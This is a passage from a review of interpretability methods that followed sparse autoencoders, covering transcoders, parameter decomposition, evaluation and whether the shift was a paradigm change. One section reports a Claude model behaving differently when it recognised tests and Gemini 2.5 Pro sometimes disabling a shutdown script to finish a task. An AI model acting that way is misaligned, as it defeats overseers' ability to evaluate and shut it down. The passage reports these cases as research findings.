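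They compared ASPD, VPD and a transcoder adapted to a single matrix on one matrix from each of three pretrained models, with an average of 32 active components. The first three columns below give scores on an odd-one-out test like the one in the VPD experiments, where guessing scores 0.20. The last three show how precise edits were. The researchers picked a feature from a separately trained SAE, removed the components that affected it most, and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. A value of 1 means the edit was no more precise than removing random components.

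| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3 8B | Edit, GPT-2 | Edit, Gemma | Edit, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components scored no better than chance for interpretability, even when the researchers ignored weak importances as the VPD team had done. In Gemma, many components also fired on the same tokens. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction loss to VPD helped slightly, but its scores on the odd-one-out test stayed far below ASPD's.

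These results don't settle whether VPD can scale. They come from the team behind a competing method, and the VPD team warns that each new model usually needs careful tuning of the importance penalty and two learning rates. The editing test also measures features at the matrix's output, which ASPD and the transcoder, unlike VPD, learn to reconstruct directly. Even so, a method that works only after extensive tuning would be hard to use on a large model, and VPD has not yet shown good results on one.

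ASPD decomposed only one matrix of Qwen-3 8B. Its largest complete decomposition covers all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues looked for the known circuit behind the Mary-and-John task that Chen and colleagues also used. They found components for several of the circuit's steps, including the detection of repeated names. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights largely suppressed the attention that normally keeps the model from repeating "John". Some components were coarser than the mechanism they belonged to, such as one for any token that follows a name.

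ASPD also gives up the conditions that set parameter decomposition apart. Its loss does not require the components to add up to the original matrix or to tolerate removal in any combination. The researchers tried adding VPD's losses for these properties, but those losses had mixed effects on VPD and generally made the transcoder worse, so ASPD leaves them out. A component can therefore reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text without being part of the matrix, a weakness that transcoders share. The interpretability and editing tests might not reveal this mistake, which VPD's adversarial masks were designed to catch.

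## What the later methods took over from sparse autoencoders

All the later methods borrow from SAEs. ASPD does so most directly, by training an SAE as part of its weight decomposition. Transcoders and crosscoders kept nearly all of the SAE training method but changed what the latents reconstruct. Parameter decomposition kept the aims and most of the evaluations, but much of its method is new.

### The training recipe

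For Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on Gemma 2 2B using the same recipe as for their MLP-output SAEs, with only two differences. These transcoders raised the model's prediction loss more than the SAEs did, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least as good as SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that one of the two implementations contains errors, that transcoders scale poorly to larger or more modern models, and that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders. A recipe tuned on SAEs may therefore put transcoders at a disadvantage.

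A year later, in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used one recipe to train SAEs, skip transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs for Google's Gemma 3 models. All four used JumpReLU and the same learning rate. The main sparsity penalty grows with the square of the difference between L0 and a chosen target, so if the target is 50, having 60 latents active is penalized as much as having 40. A second penalty discourages latents that fire very often.

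The multi-layer models also started from trained weights. Training them from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues assembled each one from the latents of trained single-layer models. Joining the dictionaries gave many duplicates, because latents at different layers often represented the same concept. The researchers therefore chose latents starting from the earliest layer, and for each one they removed the later latents whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector. They lowered the L0 target gradually as training continued.

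SAE researchers had already moved from the L1 penalty to rules that come closer to counting active latents, and later methods did the same. Draye and colleagues' CLT library supports both JumpReLU and TopK, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts TopK to allocate sparsity dynamically across a transcoder's layers. VPD approximates a count by summing the causal importances, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.25 adds 0.06 to the sum at the start and 0.57 at the end, when the sum is much closer to the number of subcomponents in use.

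Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition can both suffer from dead units. An SAE latent is dead if it never fires. Ordinary training can't revive it, because ReLU passes no gradient to a latent that is off, so SAE researchers have restarted dead latents. In VPD, a subcomponent whose importance is stuck at 0 would also get no gradient, so VPD lets through 1% of any gradient that would raise the importance. SPD had instead let the masks go slightly below zero. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this made training unstable and caused most of the spurious splitting that SPD showed when its sparsity penalty was too high.

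VPD kept the wide dictionary only in part. It had 3,072 subcomponents available for each matrix leading into an MLP but only 512 for each query matrix, though both kinds of matrix have a maximum rank of 768. After training, the layer with the most subcomponents in use had 3,709 across its six matrices, whose maximum ranks add up to 4,608. Individual matrices may still use more subcomponents than their rank, but the decomposition as a whole lacks an SAE's large surplus of latents over dimensions.

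### What parameter decomposition had to build

An SAE's encoder determines in one step whether a latent is active and how strongly. VPD has to determine these separately. The weights already fix how strongly a subcomponent responds to an input, but a strong response may not affect the output, because later layers can suppress it. VPD therefore needs a second network that estimates causal importance using activations from the entire model.

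The random and adversarial masks are also new. With an SAE, researchers usually keep the active latents, leave out the rest and check how much of the original they recover. The equivalent test for VPD uses the causal importances directly as masks. The VPD team could have trained its decomposition to do almost perfectly on this test, but it regards that as a form of cheating, since a good score would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation. Random and adversarial masks make this kind of cheating harder.

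The closest precedents for these parts lie outside SAE research. Earlier circuit researchers trained masks to pick out a subnetwork, and the VPD paper calls these masks "loosely analogous" to causal importance. But each mask applied to a whole set of inputs, and researchers used it directly as the ablation. The search for damaging masks uses projected gradient ascent, a standard tool in research on adversarial attacks.

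Training on the model's final output has a precedent in SAEs. In 2024 Dan Braun and others proposed training SAEs "end to end", with gradients passing through the rest of the language model, so that latents would capture what matters for its predictions. McDougall and colleagues used a refined version to fine-tune some of their SAEs and transcoders. Braun later helped design all three main parameter decomposition methods, which also compare final outputs. A direct influence seems likely, although a shared author doesn't prove one.

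### Evaluation

Researchers kept plotting L0 against reconstruction quality for every later method. This habit also affects which SAEs and transcoders they use. The recommended *Gemma Scope* SAEs have an L0 close to 100. *Gemma Scope* had no recommended transcoders, so *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chose them by hand, with L0 values between 70 and 115 in the first 11 layers. An L0 near 100 thus went from a convention for SAEs to a default for transcoders, though nobody had shown that 100 was the right number for either.

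The later methods also took over automated descriptions. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) shows a typical way of producing them for SAEs. Claude described each latent from texts that activated it at various strengths, and a detection test scored the descriptions. In a stricter test, a language model had to pick the correct text from four, where the other three came from latents with similar descriptions.

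The intruder test for VPD is much the same, except that the judge gets no description. The team used causal importance instead of activation strength and matched the intruders by how densely they activated other subcomponents. It also followed OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs in converting prediction loss into a share of training compute.

These tests make comparison between methods convenient, but they can't check VPD's distinctive claim that its units are parts of the network's mechanism.

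### Software and hosting

Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced Neuronpedia in March 2024 as a platform for research on SAEs. It hosts pages where anyone can look up a latent, its description and the texts that activate it. In May 2025 the site also began hosting attribution graphs publicly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library, circuit-tracer, built by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski under the guidance of Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, connected the library to the site.

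The first attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B needed no new dictionary, because circuit-tracer used the transcoders from *Gemma Scope*. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June. Hovering over a node shows its description, as it does for an SAE latent.

Several organisations then shared the work of training dictionaries. According to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), four teams trained and compared eleven types of transcoder for the joint report of August 2025. The same collaboration produced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. EleutherAI released a CLT training library, which is a modified copy of Sparsify, its code for training SAEs. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT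 for GPT-OSS 20B.

CLT-Forge, the 2026 library from Draye and colleagues, draws on most of these tools. Like the SAE library SAELens, it can compute activations during training instead of storing them, and it rescales them by a factor estimated from the first batches. It uses circuit-tracer to build attribution graphs from its CLTs. Its interface is simpler than Neuronpedia's, and researchers can extend it. The library also exploits sparsity in the decoder by looking up only the active latents' decoder vectors once few enough latents are active.

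Support for transcoders sometimes lagged behind support for SAEs. *Key-Value Memories* had to load its transcoders separately because the version of SAELens it used couldn't read them. It also reports no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had SAEs. SAELens's developers have since split its architectures into separate classes, partly to make new ones easier to add.

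VPD has its own library and viewer, although its attribution graphs follow the familiar format.

The table summarises what each method kept.

| | Transcoders | Crosscoders | CLTs | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide dictionary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Available, but mostly unused |
| Sparsity control | L1, TopK or JumpReLU | L1, BatchTopK or JumpReLU | JumpReLU or TopK | Penalties on causal importance |
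| What the units reconstruct | One MLP's output | Activations from several layers or models | Several MLPs' outputs | The weights and the final output |
| L0 against reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, counting causal importances |
| Automated descriptions or ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main shared software | circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia | Open weights in *Gemma Scope 2* | circuit-tracer, CLT-Forge | Its own |

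### The people

Many researchers worked on both SAEs and their successors. Lee Sharkey published an early report on SAEs in 2022 and worked with Hoagy Cunningham on one of the first SAE papers for language models in 2023. Sharkey then moved on to parameter decomposition. Cunningham helped write *Circuit Tracing*, as did Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton, who had led Anthropic's SAE papers of 2023 and 2024.

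Bart Bussmann and two colleagues devised BatchTopK for SAEs. Bussmann later joined the VPD team, where he trained the BatchTopK transcoders that VPD was compared with. Callum McDougall co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* and is the first author of *Gemma Scope 2*. Neel Nanda worked on both *Gemma Scope* releases and on the first thorough study of transcoders.

The organisations behind these methods also overlap. Tom McGrath led Goodfire's SAE project in 2024, and the VPD team thanks him in particular for his feedback. Curt Tigges was science director at Decode Research when circuit-tracer came out, and by 2026 he was at Goodfire, where the VPD team thanked him as a colleague. Chris Olah and other Anthropic researchers also discussed the VPD work in detail with the team.

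The later methods also drew people and ideas from outside SAE research. Michael Hanna traced the greater-than circuit through GPT-2's own neurons in 2023, before he helped write circuit-tracer. Attribution graphs draw at least as much on that kind of circuit analysis as on SAEs.

### Inherited defects

The later methods also took over four weaknesses of SAEs, to differing degrees:

- Feature splitting continues in transcoders, whose latents multiply as the dictionary grows, but VPD largely avoids it.
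- The choice of training text affects which units a method finds.
- Reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the model's activity remains unexplained.
- Automated descriptions can mislead.

Goodfire found that several latents can fire on similar inputs, which it calls "echo" features and considers related to feature splitting. An L1 penalty is the same for two latents at half strength as for one at full strength, so it doesn't discourage this duplication. For the same reason, crosscoders could split one shared feature into two exclusive latents. Turning up one echo was usually enough to promote a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required turning down several. Goodfire suggests that the model may restore a feature after a single ablation. Chen and colleagues saw similar redundancy when they removed CLT latents one at a time.

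Training data had a large effect on Goodfire's SAE for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Training on a million chat conversations gave the best latents for steering chats. Training on web text gave interesting latents that transferred less well, perhaps because important features appear on the special tokens that mark out a conversation. Adding more varied text increased the number of dead latents. McDougall and colleagues dealt with the dependence on training data by fine-tuning every model in their release, including transcoders and crosscoders, on replies written by the chat versions of Gemma. The VPD team suggests taking advantage of it by decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts, which might take much less compute than decomposing it on all its training data.

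The later methods changed how reconstruction error is handled more than they changed the error itself. When Goodfire altered an SAE latent, it added the original error back unchanged, as attribution graphs do. VPD's remainder is an improvement in principle, because training requires the model to work with or without it. Draye and colleagues tried training CLTs directly for a high replacement score instead of low reconstruction error, but the results were noisy and unstable.

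Most methods for labelling latents show a language model the tokens on which a latent fires, so they miss latents whose role is to predict the next token. Lin describes a transcoder latent that the old method labelled "citation numbers". The token after each activation was "8", and a new method that looks at those following tokens labelled the latent "say 8". Another latent's label mentioned locations, political words and code, although the tokens it promoted were cities. Lin expects the new method to miss subtler patterns in long texts, but had not yet found an example.

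VPD's automatic labels have similar gaps. They missed that two query subcomponents tend to respond to the tokens just after the first one in a sequence, whatever those tokens are. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that high scores on automated tests are not very reassuring either.

### SAEs after their successors arrived

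Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, but that December it released far more SAEs than before. The release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for three places in every layer, some with about a million latents, for both the pretrained and the chat models. McDougall and colleagues say they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models behave internally. They had not made fundamental SAE research a priority again.

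The team behind the release also recommends SAEs on the residual stream for finding features tied to a behaviour, and transcoders for circuit analysis. In early 2026 Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration used the collection to explore safety-relevant features and circuits in the largest Gemma 3 chat model. Researchers still seem to use SAEs to search a model for concepts, but no longer to explain its computation.

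New SAE designs also kept appearing. In October 2026 Noroozi and colleagues tried removing parts of the activation vector before training an SAE. They measured how changes at one layer of Gemma 2 2B affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and kept the 1,536 most influential of 2,304 directions. This improved their results with the unprocessed activations, but it added little to their new SAE design, and only when very few latents were allowed. Like attribution graphs and parameter decomposition, this approach to SAE training takes downstream effects into account.

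By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated the interface and API that let people steer Llama 3 through SAE latents. Two months later, researchers there completed the VPD paper. The timing fits a move away from SAEs, but Goodfire gave no reason in its notice, and a company might retire a demonstration built on a 2024 model for ordinary commercial reasons. The deprecation is therefore only weak evidence about whether Goodfire's researchers still use SAEs.

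## Reversal or refinement: the case for each reading

Whether the shift away from SAEs was a reversal or a refinement depends on which parts of the SAE programme were essential to it. A list of changes can't settle this, because every successor changed something about SAEs. Philosophers of science have proposed ways to distinguish the essential parts of a research programme from the rest.

### What would count as a reversal

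In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on normal science. They share a paradigm, meaning a set of concepts, methods and standards for good work, and they use it to solve puzzles. If they find enough anomalies, or results they can't explain, the field enters a crisis and researchers begin to question its basic assumptions. The crisis ends when most of them adopt a new paradigm that handles the anomalies better. Kuhn also held that scientists don't abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

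In 1970, Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation were one such core. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist, and the theory that eventually explained the orbit replaced Newton's law of gravitation. Lakatos counted a change to the belt as progress if it correctly predicted something new, and he called a programme degenerating if it only patched its failures.

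On these terms, a later method refines the SAE programme if it keeps the core. It reverses the programme if it gives up a core claim and offers a replacement. No official statement of the core exists, but three claims seem essential:

- The direction claim: a network represents features as directions in activation space, and few features are active on any one input.
- The dictionary claim: researchers can recover those features by training a sparse dictionary without labels.
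- The circuit claim: connections between such features explain what the network does.

The circuit claim is older than SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues describe their team's approach as finding features and then working out how they interact. They point to earlier circuits that researchers built from single neurons in vision models. Choices such as the L1 penalty, the dictionary width and the layer the dictionary reads from belong to the protective belt.

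| Method | Direction claim | Dictionary claim | Circuit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders and CLTs | Kept, with separate directions for reading and writing | Kept, but the dictionary imitates a computation | Kept, and easier to test |
| Crosscoders | Kept, with one direction per layer or model | Kept | Kept in the causal variants, unused in model diffing |
| VPD | Demoted: features depend on mechanisms | Replaced by a search for parts of the weights | Kept, with subcomponents as nodes |
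| ASPD | Kept | Kept, alongside a decomposition of the weights | Kept, with features and weight components as nodes |

In VPD, features can still lie along directions, and subcomponents still read and write them, but the basic units are mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, because otherwise nobody could split it into separate working parts. This keeps the assumption of sparsity but applies it to mechanisms instead of features.

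### One family of methods

Ameisen and colleagues group SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders together as "sparse coding models", and think someone will probably develop better methods than cross-layer transcoders. On this view, SAEs were an early tool for finding features, and researchers replaced them as they would any other tool.

Sharkey, the best-known advocate of a break, accepts most of this. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) treats the attribution-graph papers as good work within the same programme as SAEs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about parameter decomposition.

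The later sparse coding methods also pass Lakatos's test at least sometimes. Before they read the text, Dunefsky and colleagues used a transcoder circuit to guess that a latent fired on semicolons in citations. Haiku's attribution graph suggested a planned rhyme, which the researchers had not expected but confirmed by intervening on the model. Other predictions failed, including Google DeepMind's expectation that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

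*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is further evidence for continuity. Its co-authors include Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They went on to pursue very different strategies, but in January 2025 they could still agree on a list of the field's unsolved problems. Kuhn would expect this of researchers who share a paradigm, although people often sign a broad review without agreeing on much else.

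The continuity reading has two weaknesses. First, it can be made true by definition. If the core is only "find parts and trace how they interact", then even the work on neuron circuits that preceded SAEs belongs to the same programme, and almost nothing could count as a break. Second, it hides a change in what researchers claim about the dictionary. They originally hoped to recover the features that a network already has. Anthropic's crosscoder paper acknowledges that each new method moves further from the literal network in exchange for a simpler description. One CLT latent, for example, may stand for a whole chain of copies in the model.

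Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text and having to reproduce each MLP's output separately will keep a CLT close to the model's own mechanism. They don't claim that either guarantees this, so they test the mechanism afterwards. For a CLT, "recover" has therefore come to mean something closer to "build a useful substitute and check it".

The family also has an anomaly that larger dictionaries seem to make worse. Ameisen and colleagues found no general latent for saying "during" in the twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, and the latents seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. They call SAEs and transcoders a "flat" instrument and think the field probably needs dictionaries with both broad and narrow features. Several groups have proposed such SAEs. This work looks like normal science because it would repair the dictionary while keeping all three claims.

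### The wrong unit

Sharkey thinks interpretability research already has a paradigm, contrary to the common view. He thinks the field inherited it from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of networks of simple units. The paradigm includes the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that representations can overlap.

Within this paradigm Sharkey sees "waves", which behave like small paradigms. In the wave of roughly 2012 to 2021, researchers studied neurons and ran into trouble because many neurons are polysemantic. The next wave began in 2022 with detailed work on superposition, and sparse dictionaries became its main tool. By June 2025 he felt that DeepMind's negative results, on top of earlier problems, had put this wave in crisis too.

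His list of anomalies includes feature splitting, multidimensional features, features spread over several layers or attention heads, and mixed results on practical tasks. Nobody has satisfactorily defined a feature, or explained why features have the geometry they do. The argument is strong because one mistake could explain several of these problems. If features result from mechanisms, for example, their geometry needs no separate explanation, as Braun and colleagues argued for the Einstein latent.

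*mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates how a missing concept can create false puzzles. An observer notices a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and decides that it "must be polysemantic", whereas a physicist would recognise it as entropy. The essay disagrees with Sharkey about whether the field has a good paradigm, but the example supports his suspicion that researchers may be using the wrong units.

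The VPD team adds that transcoders replace a layer with functions of a different mathematical form. This makes it hard to match a transcoder's parts to particular weights, and therefore hard to edit the model precisely or predict its behavior on text unlike what researchers studied.

Parameter decomposition has so far resolved only some of the anomalies. VPD largely avoided feature splitting and found attention mechanisms that span several heads, but only in one four-layer model. Multidimensional mechanisms are still a problem, and VPD's one practical demonstration was the emoticon edit.

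Sharkey wrote that the ideas behind parameter decomposition "certainly do not yet constitute" a third wave, and that better methods, experiments and a new consensus would have to come first. The researcher Adam Shai doubted that the change was fundamental. In a comment on the post, he rewrote part of Sharkey's argument as a case for "Activation Decomposition", to show that it worked much the same with activations in place of parameters. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most of the previous wave's ideas because he and his colleagues designed it to solve that wave's anomalies.

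Another commenter questioned Sharkey's claim that no mechanism can go missing if the components add up to the original weights, because a researcher might explain many small components and be left with a large one that nobody understands. The objection seems right. The sum condition guarantees that the components account for all the weights, but not that people can understand them. Sharkey allows that some components may not be simple.

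Both programmes also aim to find short descriptions. An SAE describes an activation vector by listing the active latents and their strengths. VPD describes the weights in use by specifying the subcomponents and listing which ones an input needs. The VPD team acknowledges that this is only a proxy for its goal of a short description of the computation.

It also kept the attribution graph, along with some of its faults. When an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change in an upstream node barely affects it, so the gradient is close to zero and the graph shows a weak edge. Removing that node entirely might still redirect the head. Using subcomponents instead of latents as nodes does not fix this.

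### The return to activation features

ASPD weakens the case for reversal. Cao and colleagues regard activations and weights as complementary, and use activation features to choose between the many possible decompositions of a matrix. In the MLP at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox feed a weight component that responds to those names. This component feeds another that responds to news in general, which writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. Their account adds the relevant weights to a circuit of features, so it extends the circuit claim.

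Cao and colleagues even classify the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition. They have mathematical grounds for this, since one can write both as sums of rank-one parts that switch on and off. But neither ASPD nor a transcoder has to meet the conditions that Braun and colleagues relied on to tie the parts to the network's own weights. Parameter decomposition in Braun and colleagues' sense is therefore a different claim about the network, despite the similar formulas.

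The two sides also use different standards of success. In one test, Cao and colleagues use a separately trained SAE to find the feature that each weight component affects most. A language model then rates from 1 to 3 how similar the component and feature are in meaning, and the researchers subtract the rating for random pairs.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
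| Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

VPD's low scores count against it only if a good weight component should correspond to an SAE latent, and Sharkey's argument gives no reason to expect that. The VPD team judges its components by whether they survive adversarial ablation, which ASPD does not train for. Kuhn thought that supporters of rival paradigms often talk past each other in this way. But the choice of test does not explain all of VPD's low scores, because VPD also scored near chance on the two larger models in the odd-one-out test, which is similar to one the VPD team used.

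Parameter decomposition is therefore an attempt to reverse the dictionary claim and the central place that SAE researchers gave to features. It hasn't yet succeeded, because its evidence comes mostly from toy networks and one small language model. Even a successful reversal could be ordinary progress for the field under Sharkey's own scheme, in which normal science is a series of small paradigm shifts inside a larger paradigm.

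### Retreat from full reverse engineering

Google DeepMind's team questioned the goal that both kinds of successor share. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team turned from complete reverse engineering to problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, over the same year that it put SAE research aside. The team now wants projects to have a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. It also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

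The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind researchers would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

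Nanda's team had a similar experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining the model's activations.

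These cases challenge both kinds of successor. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extends its lessons to transcoders and crosscoders, which the team found to have similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. It also proposes judging ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks instead of by reconstruction error, and VPD has few such results so far.

The team also argues that reconstruction error isn't just interference from superposition, because it shows no sign of going away and larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. This argument bears directly on the dictionary claim.

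The team also had reasons for the change that are unrelated to how networks work. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, gives particular weight to the possibility of very advanced AI in two to five years, and looks for problems that suit its skills. These are sensible reasons to move staff, but they aren't evidence against the direction, dictionary or circuit claims. The post presents ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not call for it to stop. It still recommends SAEs for discovering unexpected things inside a model, and attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports a bleaker view, that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

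The pragmatic turn is also not a paradigm change in Kuhn's sense, since the team offers a way to choose projects but no new account of what networks are made of. One reader of the post defended it with Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by being "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems". Kuhn meant problems that practitioners regard as acute, and the practitioners here disagree about which problems those are. Nanda's team includes the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The VPD team cares more about whether an explanation matches the network's mechanism. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers judge interpretability only against methods that never look inside a model, the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, even if it produced no understanding.

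*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by an OpenAI researcher, defends the older goal of full understanding and names circuit tracing and the early parameter decomposition methods as other routes to it. The post compares full understanding to a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, whereas behavioural tests yield a few clues at a time. It also argues that the field can measure its progress, because the strictest metrics still give every method a score of zero. Those scores leave room for improvement, but they also suggest that the goal is far away. A commenter doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and asked how a goal of good partial answers would differ from the pragmatic one.

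### Programmes outside the lineage

Some newer work keeps too little of the SAE programme to count as a refinement or a reversal of it. For example, some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. Cao and colleagues cite "activation oracles", from late 2025, as one such method. These methods study activations, as SAEs do, but produce a written answer instead of a list of latents or a circuit. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to such an explanation, and the explanation may include thoughts that the model being described never had.

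OpenAI's weight-sparse models are a closer relative. SAEs and their successors are used to find sparse parts in an ordinary network, whereas OpenAI trains a new network with very few connections. This approach keeps the circuit claim but doesn't need a dictionary, because the nodes of its circuits are the network's own neurons and attention channels (single coordinates inside an attention head). In that respect it is closer to the neuron circuits studied before SAEs than to SAEs themselves.

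The circuits are far smaller than earlier ones. A well-known 2022 circuit for the Mary-and-John task has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports explaining behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new models because OpenAI trained them to be readable, whereas the earlier circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which was not trained that way. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Other researchers have also questioned whether circuits of this kind match the models' actual computations.

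The post suggests that researchers could tie a sparse model's internal representations to those of an existing model on a narrow set of texts. The sparse model would then be a readable stand-in for the existing model, much like a replacement model built from transcoders. Researchers would again have to check whether the stand-in computes its answers in the same way as the original.
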